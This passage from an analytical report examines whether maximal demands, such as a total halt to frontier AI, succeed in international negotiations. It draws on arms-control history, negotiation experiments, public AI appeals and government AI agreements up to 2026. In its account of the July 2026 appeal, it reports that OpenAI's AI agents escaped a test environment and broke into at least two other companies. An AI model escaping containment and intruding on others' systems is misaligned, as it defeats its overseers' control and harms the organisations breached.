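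All of these assume that different terms might have worked, which is doubtful. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure "overdetermined" because the two governments wanted incompatible things, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the US administration had lost hope in the plan by mid-1946. If they are right, a modest proposal would have failed too, so the Baruch Plan's failure is poor evidence against large demands.

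### The test-ban talks, 1958–63

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a permanent end to all nuclear tests. They stopped testing during the talks, but only after seven months of "many hurried tests", according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023).

Western governments wanted inspections as well as a nuclear test ban, because an underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake. In 1958, scientists from both blocs estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would look the same on a seismograph as a five-kiloton underground explosion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. Inspectors would have to visit the site to tell which it was, and the United States suggested 20 visits a year.

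The ban itself would have had drawbacks for both sides. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that the pause was delaying new weapons, and a Soviet negotiator later said his country had resumed testing because the Americans were ahead. Inspections would have been a much greater burden for the Soviet Union, a closed society that relied on secrecy. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said more than three a year would amount to spying. The Soviet Union had taken the same view in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air. The terms were identical, but the Soviet Union had far more to hide and refused within two weeks.

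The two countries traded counter-offers on inspections for three years. TIME records that the Soviet Union offered three visits in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961. By then the pause in testing had ended, because the Soviet Union had resumed tests that autumn and the United States had followed. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces this belief to two informal conversations that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, held without an interpreter. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. In February 1963 the United States came down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

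The two sides never agreed on the number of on-site inspections. When the final round opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three a year. The negotiators turned to an Anglo-American draft from the previous August that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. They agreed on it in ten days. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

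A difference of about four inspections a year seems too small to have kept the two sides apart. The Harvard Crimson argued in 1963 that both governments had tacitly given way on the principle, the Americans by admitting that a few inspections were enough and the Soviets by admitting that some might be necessary. *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (1984) blames factions in both countries that resisted any compromise. But the Soviets may never have accepted the principle. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963, Office of the Historian), an American negotiator reported that his Soviet counterpart rejected any scientific basis for the number of inspections.

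The simplest explanation for the partial ban is that it didn't need inspectors, because governments could detect atmospheric tests from abroad. ADST (2016) adds that the Western powers had long preferred a partial ban to a full one they couldn't verify, which they feared would set a bad precedent. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made both leaders keener to agree on something.

The partial ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the development of weapons. The United States began preparing more powerful underground tests before the treaty was in force, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

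### The zero option, 1981–87

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any capital in western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to put 572 American missiles in Europe in response, starting in 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. In November 1981 President Reagan opened by demanding that the Soviet Union scrap every SS-20 and all its older missiles of similar range. In return, the United States would cancel its planned missiles.

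Under the proposal, the Soviet Union would have destroyed about 600 missiles it had already built, while the United States would only have canceled a planned deployment. Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that it was absurd to expect the Soviets to agree. Critics suspected that some of the proposal's Pentagon supporters favored it because Moscow would refuse.

The Soviet Union offered instead to reduce its missiles in Europe to the number that Britain and France had, if the Americans deployed none. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, on a walk in the woods near Geneva, worked out a private compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe. Both governments turned it down. Reagan said in 1983 that he would accept equal numbers above zero as an interim step, but that didn't produce an agreement either. When the first American missiles arrived that November, the Soviet delegation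 walked out.

The talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which went beyond the original demand by eliminating all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow also accepted on-site inspections of a kind it had refused for decades. The treaty held until 2019.

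Reagan's supporters credit his firmness, and above all the deployment, which gave the United States real missiles to trade. Others credit Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and didn't think the SS-20s made his country safer. The two accounts are compatible. Any Soviet leader would have wanted the American missiles in West Germany removed, because they could strike Soviet territory within minutes, but Gorbachev's predecessors faced the same missiles and didn't sign. Without him, the zero option would probably be a standard example of an excessive demand.

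Holding out also had drawbacks. While the talks were stalled, the number of deployed SS-20s rose from about 250 to more than 400, and Europe went through some of the tensest years of the Cold War. But the 1982 compromise would have left missiles on both sides, and later negotiators might not have removed them.

### Bans without the main possessors

The governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines went ahead without the states that objected. In 1996 Canada invited all countries to sign a total ban, with no exceptions, by the end of 1997. Most of the governments that supported the ban would give up little by signing, but countries with a hostile neighbour would lose a cheap way of defending a border. In 1997 the United States asked for an exception for Korea and more time to comply. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

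Campaigners for a total ban on anti-personnel mines got one in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and its members have since destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Five members that border Russia have left: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, then Finland and Poland early in 2026. About 160 members remain. One of them, Ukraine, said in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation.

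The ban worked best where governments had little need of mines. Supporters argue that it put pressure even on states outside it, and the United States did restrict its own use of mines for many years. But Russia has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine, and the five countries left the ban because they feared Russia.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, is a purer example of a total demand. The nuclear powers boycotted the talks and said they preferred to disarm step by step, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty envisages. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons, and 74 countries had become full members by late 2025. No country has withdrawn, which is unsurprising because the members had no nuclear weapons to give up. The treaty has not yet eliminated any warheads. Supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, but that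 may take decades to judge.

Neither ban is a good model for limits on frontier AI if the United States or China does not join. A landmine ban still protects civilians in the countries that follow it, but a halt to frontier AI development would protect nobody unless the leading developers took part.

### The Montreal Protocol

People often cite the ozone talks of the 1980s as proof that it is better to start small. The first agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, mostly committed countries to research. Finke notes that it left restrictions to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals that destroy ozone, by the end of the century. In 1990 its members turned this into a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

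But the United States opened the final round of talks by asking for cuts of about 95%, while the European Community offered little more than a cap on production. The two sides compromised on a cut of one half. The cost of the cuts would fall on a fairly small number of chemical companies and their customers.

Two provisions made the later tightening possible. Members could deepen the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which bound all members without a new round of ratification. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, financial aid. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out of the treaty.

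Other factors probably contributed as much to the Montreal Protocol's success as its design did. Soon after the signing, scientists showed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Chemical companies, including DuPont, the largest producer, found substitutes they could sell at a profit, so giving up CFCs became cheaper every year. A strict limit on AI may well become harder to adopt over time, because governments that postpone it will later be asking companies to give up larger revenues and armed forces to give up systems they have come to rely on.

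### Do maximal demands fail?

| Case | Opening demand | Who bore most of the cost | What the main rivals accepted | How they could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921 | No new capital ships for ten years, scrapping, limits on smaller ships | The United States in tonnage, Japan in relative strength | Most of it, within three months | Watching shipyards |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International control of all dangerous atomic activity | The Soviet Union first, the United States later | Nothing | Inspectors with free access |
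| Test ban, 1958 | An end to all tests, with inspections | Weapons programmes on both sides, Soviet secrecy | A ban on tests above ground, after five years | Instruments outside the testing country |
| Zero option, 1981 | No land-based intermediate-range missiles | The Soviet Union | All of it and more, after six years | On-site inspection |
| Landmines, 1996 | A total ban | States with hostile neighbours | Nothing (others signed) | Mainly members' own reports |
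| Nuclear ban, 2017 | A total ban | Nobody who signed | Nothing (others signed) | Existing inspections of members' civilian plants |
| Ozone, 1986 | Cuts of about 95% in CFCs | Chemical producers and users | Cuts of half, then a full phase-out | Production and trade figures |

Maximal demands sometimes succeed. Two of the rivals' opening demands succeeded almost completely, and negotiators in the ozone talks agreed to the original demand and went beyond it within a few years.

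Modest demands can also fail, or succeed without changing anything. Hughes reminded his audience of the peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907, which discussed limiting armaments and produced resolutions calling for further study. Governments agreed to those easily, but the arms race continued and ended in the First World War.

The demands that rivals accepted were usually total in depth but narrow in scope, probably because each side could still defend itself by other means. Hughes proposed to stop building one type of ship, and navies remained free to build others. The INF Treaty removed every missile in one category but left both superpowers with thousands of long-range warheads and similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Baruch wanted control of a whole technology, and his plan failed. This pattern is discouraging for a total halt to frontier AI, which would cover the technology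 that both governments expect to matter most, but more encouraging for a complete ban on one dangerous activity.

It seems to help when both sides give up similar amounts, but this can't be essential, since the INF Treaty required very unequal concessions. When each side makes its concessions may matter more. Under either the Baruch Plan or Gromyko's reply, one side would have had to make itself vulnerable first and trust the other to follow. Under the INF Treaty, both sides destroyed missiles over the same three years while inspectors watched.

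New leaders made a difference in some cases. Gorbachev is the obvious example, and President Harding, who called the Washington conference, had replaced Wilson only that year. But the same leaders can also change their minds, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did when they signed the partial test ban after a frightening crisis, having failed for two years to agree on a full one. Negotiators can't plan on a new leader or a change of mind, but these cases show that today's refusal isn't necessarily final and that it can be useful to have a complete proposal ready.

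The outcomes of these talks best fit the explanation that rivals agree to limits when they can check compliance. They agreed to stop building battleships and testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, both of which they could observe, but failed to agree on underground tests, which would have required on-site inspectors. But what governments can check depends partly on what they are willing to allow. The Soviet Union could have admitted inspectors in 1963, as it did in 1987. By this measure, limits on large data centres have better prospects than limits on research, which is hard to check, like the aircraft that Hughes left out.

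The record gives less support to the idea that governments can start with a partial limit and tighten it later. A right to tighten limits is useful only if the members still want to use it when the time comes. Governments tightened limits very successfully under the Montreal Protocol, but the partial test ban didn't lead to a full one for 33 years, and the full ban, opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force. Underground testing was good enough for the weapons laboratories, and with less fallout the public had less reason to complain. The naval powers did extend their limits to cruisers in 1930, but the whole system collapsed a few years later.

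We can't tell from seven cases which of these features matters most, especially as they often occur together. The cases are also famous, and historians are more likely to remember a dramatic opening demand than a quiet negotiation that went nowhere. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the rich history of the Baruch Plan is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how the people involved made their decisions and giving less weight to the outcome.

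Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons, and two of these are directly relevant to how much a government might give up. Everyone in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but AI may not cause comparable harm before governments have to decide. And once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it can safely stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful.

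## Does a high opening demand move the other side or end the talks?

When Reagan proposed the zero option in 1981, outsiders could not tell whether he wanted a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, expected to settle for a reduction, or was mainly trying to win over the European public. A call for a total halt to AI development is just as ambiguous, and a rival's response depends partly on how it interprets the call.

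A demand is a sincere minimum if the government making it would rather have no agreement than accept less. Anyone who thinks only a full halt reduces the danger should treat a full halt as a sincere minimum. An opening position is a demand that a negotiator expects to reduce during the talks. A campaign goal is a public demand that activists or politicians make to change what people consider reasonable, whether or not any government accepts it soon.

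A maximal demand can be a sincere minimum, an opening position or a campaign goal, and these roles interfere with one another. If rivals mistake a sincere minimum for an opening position, they will wait for concessions. The Soviet Union had some reason to wait in the test-ban talks, because the United States kept lowering the number of inspections it asked for. Campaign goals make it harder to compromise later. A politician who has told voters that anything less than a halt is suicidal will struggle to defend a compute cap to them.

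### First offers

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the influence of a first number on later judgments. A buyer who hears a high asking price for a house tends to bid more than one who hears a low price. One explanation is that people start from the number they hear and don't move far enough away from it. Another is that a high price makes buyers think of the house's good points.

In three experiments with buyers and sellers, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, found that whichever side made the first offer got the better deal. First offers also strongly predicted the final price. But the advantage disappeared when the other negotiator thought about what the first mover would do without a deal, or about the worst price the first mover would accept. Governments employ people to find out such things, as American codebreakers did during the Washington conference.

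An extreme opening can also end the talks. Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012), in *Starting high and ending with nothing*, found in two experiments that extreme first offers offended recipients and led some to walk away. They concluded that such offers benefit the person making them only if the talks continue.

The best overall estimates come from *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, which pools 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. Because studies with striking results are more likely to be published, the paper also estimates the effects after correcting for this bias.

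| Effect | Average | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Going first, on the terms the first mover gets | +0.42 | −0.13 to +0.32 |
| Opening ambitiously, on the terms the first mover gets | +1.14 | +0.32 or more |
| Opening ambitiously, on the chance of a deal | −0.42 | Little change |
| Opening ambitiously, on how the recipient feels about the talks | −0.40 | Little change |

The evidence that ambitious openings do harm holds up better after correction than the evidence that they help. But the estimate for failed talks comes from only seven studies, because researchers often exclude negotiations that end without a deal.

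Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments with about 2,100 Americans. In the first, each participant played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings led buyers to bid more but also made them more pessimistic about reaching a deal, and anger explained more of that pessimism than any other reaction the researchers measured. The seller never lowered its price, so at the three higher prices buyers could not close the deal without exceeding their limit. This makes the experiment a better test of a sincere minimum than of an opening position.

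Whether a bold opening is worth the risk depends on how bad it would be for the talks to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bold opening cuts the chance of a deal from 80% to 70%. If failure is worth nothing, the resulting deal has to be about 14% better than the ordinary one to justify the risk. If failure is as bad as the ordinary deal is good, it has to be about 29% better. A government that fears an AI race should therefore be more careful about its opening demand than a house seller with other buyers waiting.

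These findings apply only weakly to governments. Of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and 357 involved one-off deals. A student who walks away from a made-up deal loses almost nothing and never has to face the other side again. Diplomats deal with the same counterparts for years, need approval from ministries that disagree with each other, and can take a break when they are angry. All the results on failed talks also come from negotiations over a single issue, usually price. Both the benefits and the drawbacks of ambitious offers tended to be smaller when negotiators had more issues to trade, as they would in an agreement on AI.

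Anchoring might be stronger between governments than in the experiments. The buyers knew exactly what the plant was worth to them, but no government knows what a halt to AI is worth, and someone who has no idea of the right answer may be easier to influence with a number. This is a guess that the experiments did not test.

### Asking for too much, then less

In the door-in-the-face technique, a person makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. The classic demonstration is in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975). The researchers asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders, and everyone refused. The researchers then asked the same students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and half agreed. Of the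 students who were asked only about the zoo trip, about one in six agreed.

Cialdini and colleagues explained this by reciprocity. The requester has given something up, so the other person feels they should too. To test this, they had a different person make the second request, and the effect disappeared.

Genschow and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 and got similar rates of agreement. In SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, they took this as a sign that at least some classic findings last across decades and cultures. However, Feeley and his colleagues found that the technique does much more to get people to promise a donation than to get them to hand over the money (Medical Xpress, 2012). It may also backfire with people who think less concretely, according to UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013).

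For AI, this offers some support for the idea that a government could ask for a halt, then accept a compute cap, and find the other side more willing than if it had asked for the cap from the start. It doesn't support holding out for the halt, since the technique works only if the requester retreats. It also doesn't suggest that a campaign group can demand a halt to help a government get a cap, because the same party must make both requests. The gap between agreeing and paying is worrying for a treaty, since a government that signs because it feels it owes a concession may have little interest in complying once the feeling passes.

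### Why states hold out

States can fail to agree because waiting might get them better terms, even if a bad offer doesn't anger them as it does students. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that states must first choose among the possible agreements and then enforce the one they chose. Political scientists had mostly studied enforcement. They argued that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish cheating later. Fearon accepts this but adds that a long future also makes the terms more valuable, so states bargain harder over them.

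In his model, two states can sign either of two deals. State 1 prefers the first deal, which is worth x to it each year, and state 2 prefers the second, which is worth y to state 1, where x is larger than y. Each deal is worth 1 minus that amount to state 2. Until one side gives in, the states lose c₁ and c₂ a year from having no agreement. Both discount the future at a rate r, so a low r means they care a lot about later years. If the states don't settle at once, the average wait is:

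(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Fearon gives an example in which x is 1, y is 0, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10%. The average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63%. If we lower r to 2%, so that both governments care more about the future, the average wait rises to five years and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 18%. (These are the slowest cases. The model also allows outcomes in which one side gives way sooner.)

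The wait is also shorter when the two positions are closer together. With r back at 10%, halving the distance between them, by setting x at 0.75 and y at 0.25, cuts the average wait from a year to a little under six months. Fearon takes the two deals as given, so a negotiator can't use his model to work out how much to ask for. But it suggests that a state that moves its demand further from what its rival wants should expect a longer standoff, unless it is ready to move back.

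Fear of the race, by contrast, shortens the wait for a deal. If each state loses 10 a year without one instead of 5, the average wait falls to half a year. But Fearon finds that the state with less to lose from having no agreement holds out longer and gets the terms it prefers. A government that calls for a total halt because it thinks AI might kill everyone shows how badly it needs a deal to its rival, which can use this to get concessions if it is less worried.

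Fearon's model also fits some past trade negotiations. In the trade talks that ended in 1967, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to run out. In the following decades, the United States and the European Community let a similar deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard because they expected to be bound by the result.

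When nobody can check compliance, states have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon's example is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, who cared more about winning over public opinion with arms proposals than about reaching agreement. A government can safely demand a halt that nobody could verify, because it will never have to carry out the halt. So when a government makes a maximal demand on AI, its work on verification is probably a better guide to its intentions than the demand.

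There is also an argument here for total demands. Fearon notes that states may settle faster when one solution stands out from the rest, as zero does. The test-ban negotiators spent years on the number of inspections, and AI negotiators could argue just as long about whether to cap training runs at 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁶. They would have less to argue about if both sides had already accepted a limit of zero, though getting them to accept it is the hard part. A short agreement should also be easier to settle than a lasting one, because bad terms matter less if they expire in six months.

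### Do extreme campaigners help moderate ones?

Campaigners often defend a very large demand by saying that it makes smaller ones look reasonable. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. The flank could help moderates through this contrast, but it could also harm them if people associate the two.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was always the same. The experiments separately varied whether the first group's agenda and tactics were radical or moderate.

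In the climate experiment, the moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins, and the radical ones were damaging company property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group from 69 to 73. A radical agenda did not significantly change how people saw the moderate group on any measure. In the other experiment, on animal rights, radical tactics again raised support for the moderates slightly. A radical agenda did not, though it made people identify a little more with the moderates. The radical agenda also sharply reduced support for the group that held it, from 4.5 to 2.5 in the animal rights experiment.

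This counts against the hope that demanding a total halt will make a compute cap look moderate. Most people who call for a halt to AI pursue a radical agenda by mild means, such as open letters, books and petitions. In the experiments, that combination reduced support for the group making the demand and did not increase support for anyone else. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people outside a movement judge it more by its actions than by its stated goals.

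The other evidence on radical tactics is mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes experiments in which people read fake newspaper articles about protests. In an experiment on university catering in the United Kingdom (485 participants), radicals raised support for the moderates. In an experiment on fracking in the United States (455 participants), radicals only lowered support for themselves. Surveys of 1,415 people around the time Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in 2022 linked greater awareness of the group to more support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation. But Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, also involving Willer and Feinberg, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause itself.

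Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that showing people the two groups in quick succession probably made a contrast more likely. With more time in between, participants might have blamed the moderates for the radicals' behaviour. All these studies measured public opinion, but officials in Washington or Beijing know far more about the groups involved than the public does, and in China public campaigns have much less influence on policy.

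### Four public appeals

Campaigners, researchers and company staff have already made appeals about AI, and four of the best known differ a great deal in what they asked for and who signed them.

| Appeal | What it asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a government moratorium if they refused | Many researchers, Elon Musk and other technology founders, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
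| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | The world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of all three companies |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | More than 700 people at launch, including five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but again none of those three heads |
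| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government to help build the means to slow AI development, in case this becomes necessary | More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies on the first day, including the head of Anthropic |

The statement Pacing the Frontier got by far the most support from inside the industry. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued again for a slower pace in an essay that September. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The total soon reached 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). The blogger Zvi reports in *Frontier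 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

Of the four appeals, the heads of the leading laboratories supported only the two that asked for less than a stop. Smaller demands may bring in the people whose cooperation matters, but these four cases can't show that they do.

The first two appeals are the easiest to compare, because they came about ten weeks apart and the technology had hardly changed. The company heads who hadn't signed the pause letter did sign the extinction statement, but it didn't ask them to do anything, so their willingness to sign shows little. The pause would also have affected companies unequally. OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and would have had to stop at once, while most competitors could have kept training until they reached the same level. Emad Mostaque, one AI chief executive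 who signed the pause letter, ran Stability AI, which was known for image generation and had nothing close to GPT-4.

Pacing the Frontier came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same statement might have drawn far fewer signatories in 2023, and a stronger one might have drawn nearly as many in that week of July 2026.

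The organisers also asked different people to sign. Pacing the Frontier was a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, ran both appeals for a stop, and some executives may have chosen not to sign because of the organiser or the other signatories.

The statements also differ in how soon anyone would have to act. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes Pacing the Frontier as calling for tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". People who disagree about whether it will become necessary can all sign, and so can a company that intends to deny the need when it arises. This makes signatures easier to get but postpones the hardest question, which is whether the time to slow AI has come. The pause letter raised that question directly, and its request was rejected.

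The earlier, larger demands may also have helped the later, smaller one by making a conditional slowdown look moderate, though the flank experiments give little reason to expect this from letters alone. To isolate the effect of a demand's size, researchers would need to show comparable officials or executives randomly chosen versions of one appeal, as Bechtel and Scheve did for voters with climate agreements. An experimental survey of 95 senior American policy figures shows that such people will take part in this kind of research, but it varied whether an agreement had formal enforcement, not how much the agreement required.

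## What have governments agreed to on AI so far?

Governments have asked much less of each other than campaigners ask of them. On the ladder of demands that runs from reporting accidents to a halt, they have agreed to nothing above the third rung, and most of what they have signed requires less than accident reporting. The size of a demand doesn't fully explain whether governments accept it, since the United States and China have each turned down texts that would have required very little of them.

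### The summit declarations

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. They also accepted that each country might regulate differently, and the declaration did not require any of them to pass a law.

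On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed that states should help test the most capable models before and after release. China was not among them, but the session was mainly for Britain's allies, so China probably never had the chance to accept or refuse this larger demand.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, is a better test because China attended the ministers' meeting. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, such as the ability to help someone make chemical weapons or to evade human oversight. China did not sign, but one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, joined 15 other companies in promising more, on paper, than any government did. The companies promised to set their own thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

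The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, with priorities such as wider access, fair competition and lower energy use. About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, so Britain objected at least partly because the statement didn't go far enough.

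All three governments signed a declaration in New Delhi a year later, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. It endorsed voluntary initiatives, for example to spread access to AI, and contained no concrete commitments. The United States could therefore support it even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

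In September 2026, the G20 group of large economies went further in that direction. Its ministers adopted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, under which governments should apply existing sector rules where appropriate and write new ones only for what those rules can't address, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the ministers had to overcome political differences to reach agreement. Both the United States and China signed, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. This is good evidence that the two countries can sign the same document, but a government that follows these principles will probably restrict AI developers less than it otherwise would, so the agreement provides no evidence that either country will sign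 a restriction.

The United States and China have both stopped endorsing the texts produced by a separate series of summits on military AI. At The Hague in February 2023, both countries endorsed a call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a longer text, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed non-binding principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China signed.

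### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the only binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU. China did not take part in the negotiations.

Parties must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, offer remedies to people whose rights AI systems have violated, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. A government meets this last duty by considering the question, whatever it decides, so the duty is not a maximal demand even though it concerns moratoriums and bans.

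For frontier AI, the convention's exemptions matter most, because a company could train the largest model in history without breaching it. Most research and development is exempt until systems are tested or used in ways that could interfere with rights. Each government can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other measures of its own. National defence is excluded altogether, and a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security.

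During the talks, the United States pressed for freedom to decide how to treat companies, and the other negotiators largely gave way. The concession secured an American signature, but the United States has not ratified the convention. Weakening a text to attract a reluctant power is therefore risky, because the government that won the concession may leave office before it has to fulfil its commitments.

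### The United Nations

American objections at the UN are recent. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States drafted and China co-sponsored. In July, it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Both were adopted without a vote.

In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote, neither of which can inspect AI laboratories or set limits on AI development. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on the opportunities and risks of non-military uses of AI, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting for governments and others. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

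A month after the Assembly created them, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions; 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. China and most American allies voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

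This was a very small demand. The United States would not have had to change any law, weapon or model, and two of the panel's members were American. The United States still objected to the UN having the role at all.

### Washington and Beijing before 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this as more of a "setting up the table" meeting, with no substantive agreement. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to then. It adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration.

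### A dialogue and a channel, September 2026

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told ThePrint that the Chinese side had worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, and that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

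Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, which ran from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the eight items.

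*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while China's published text calls it AI. The White House also claimed that China had agreed to the new term.

Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Because there is no threshold, a government that keeps quiet about an accident hasn't broken any promise.

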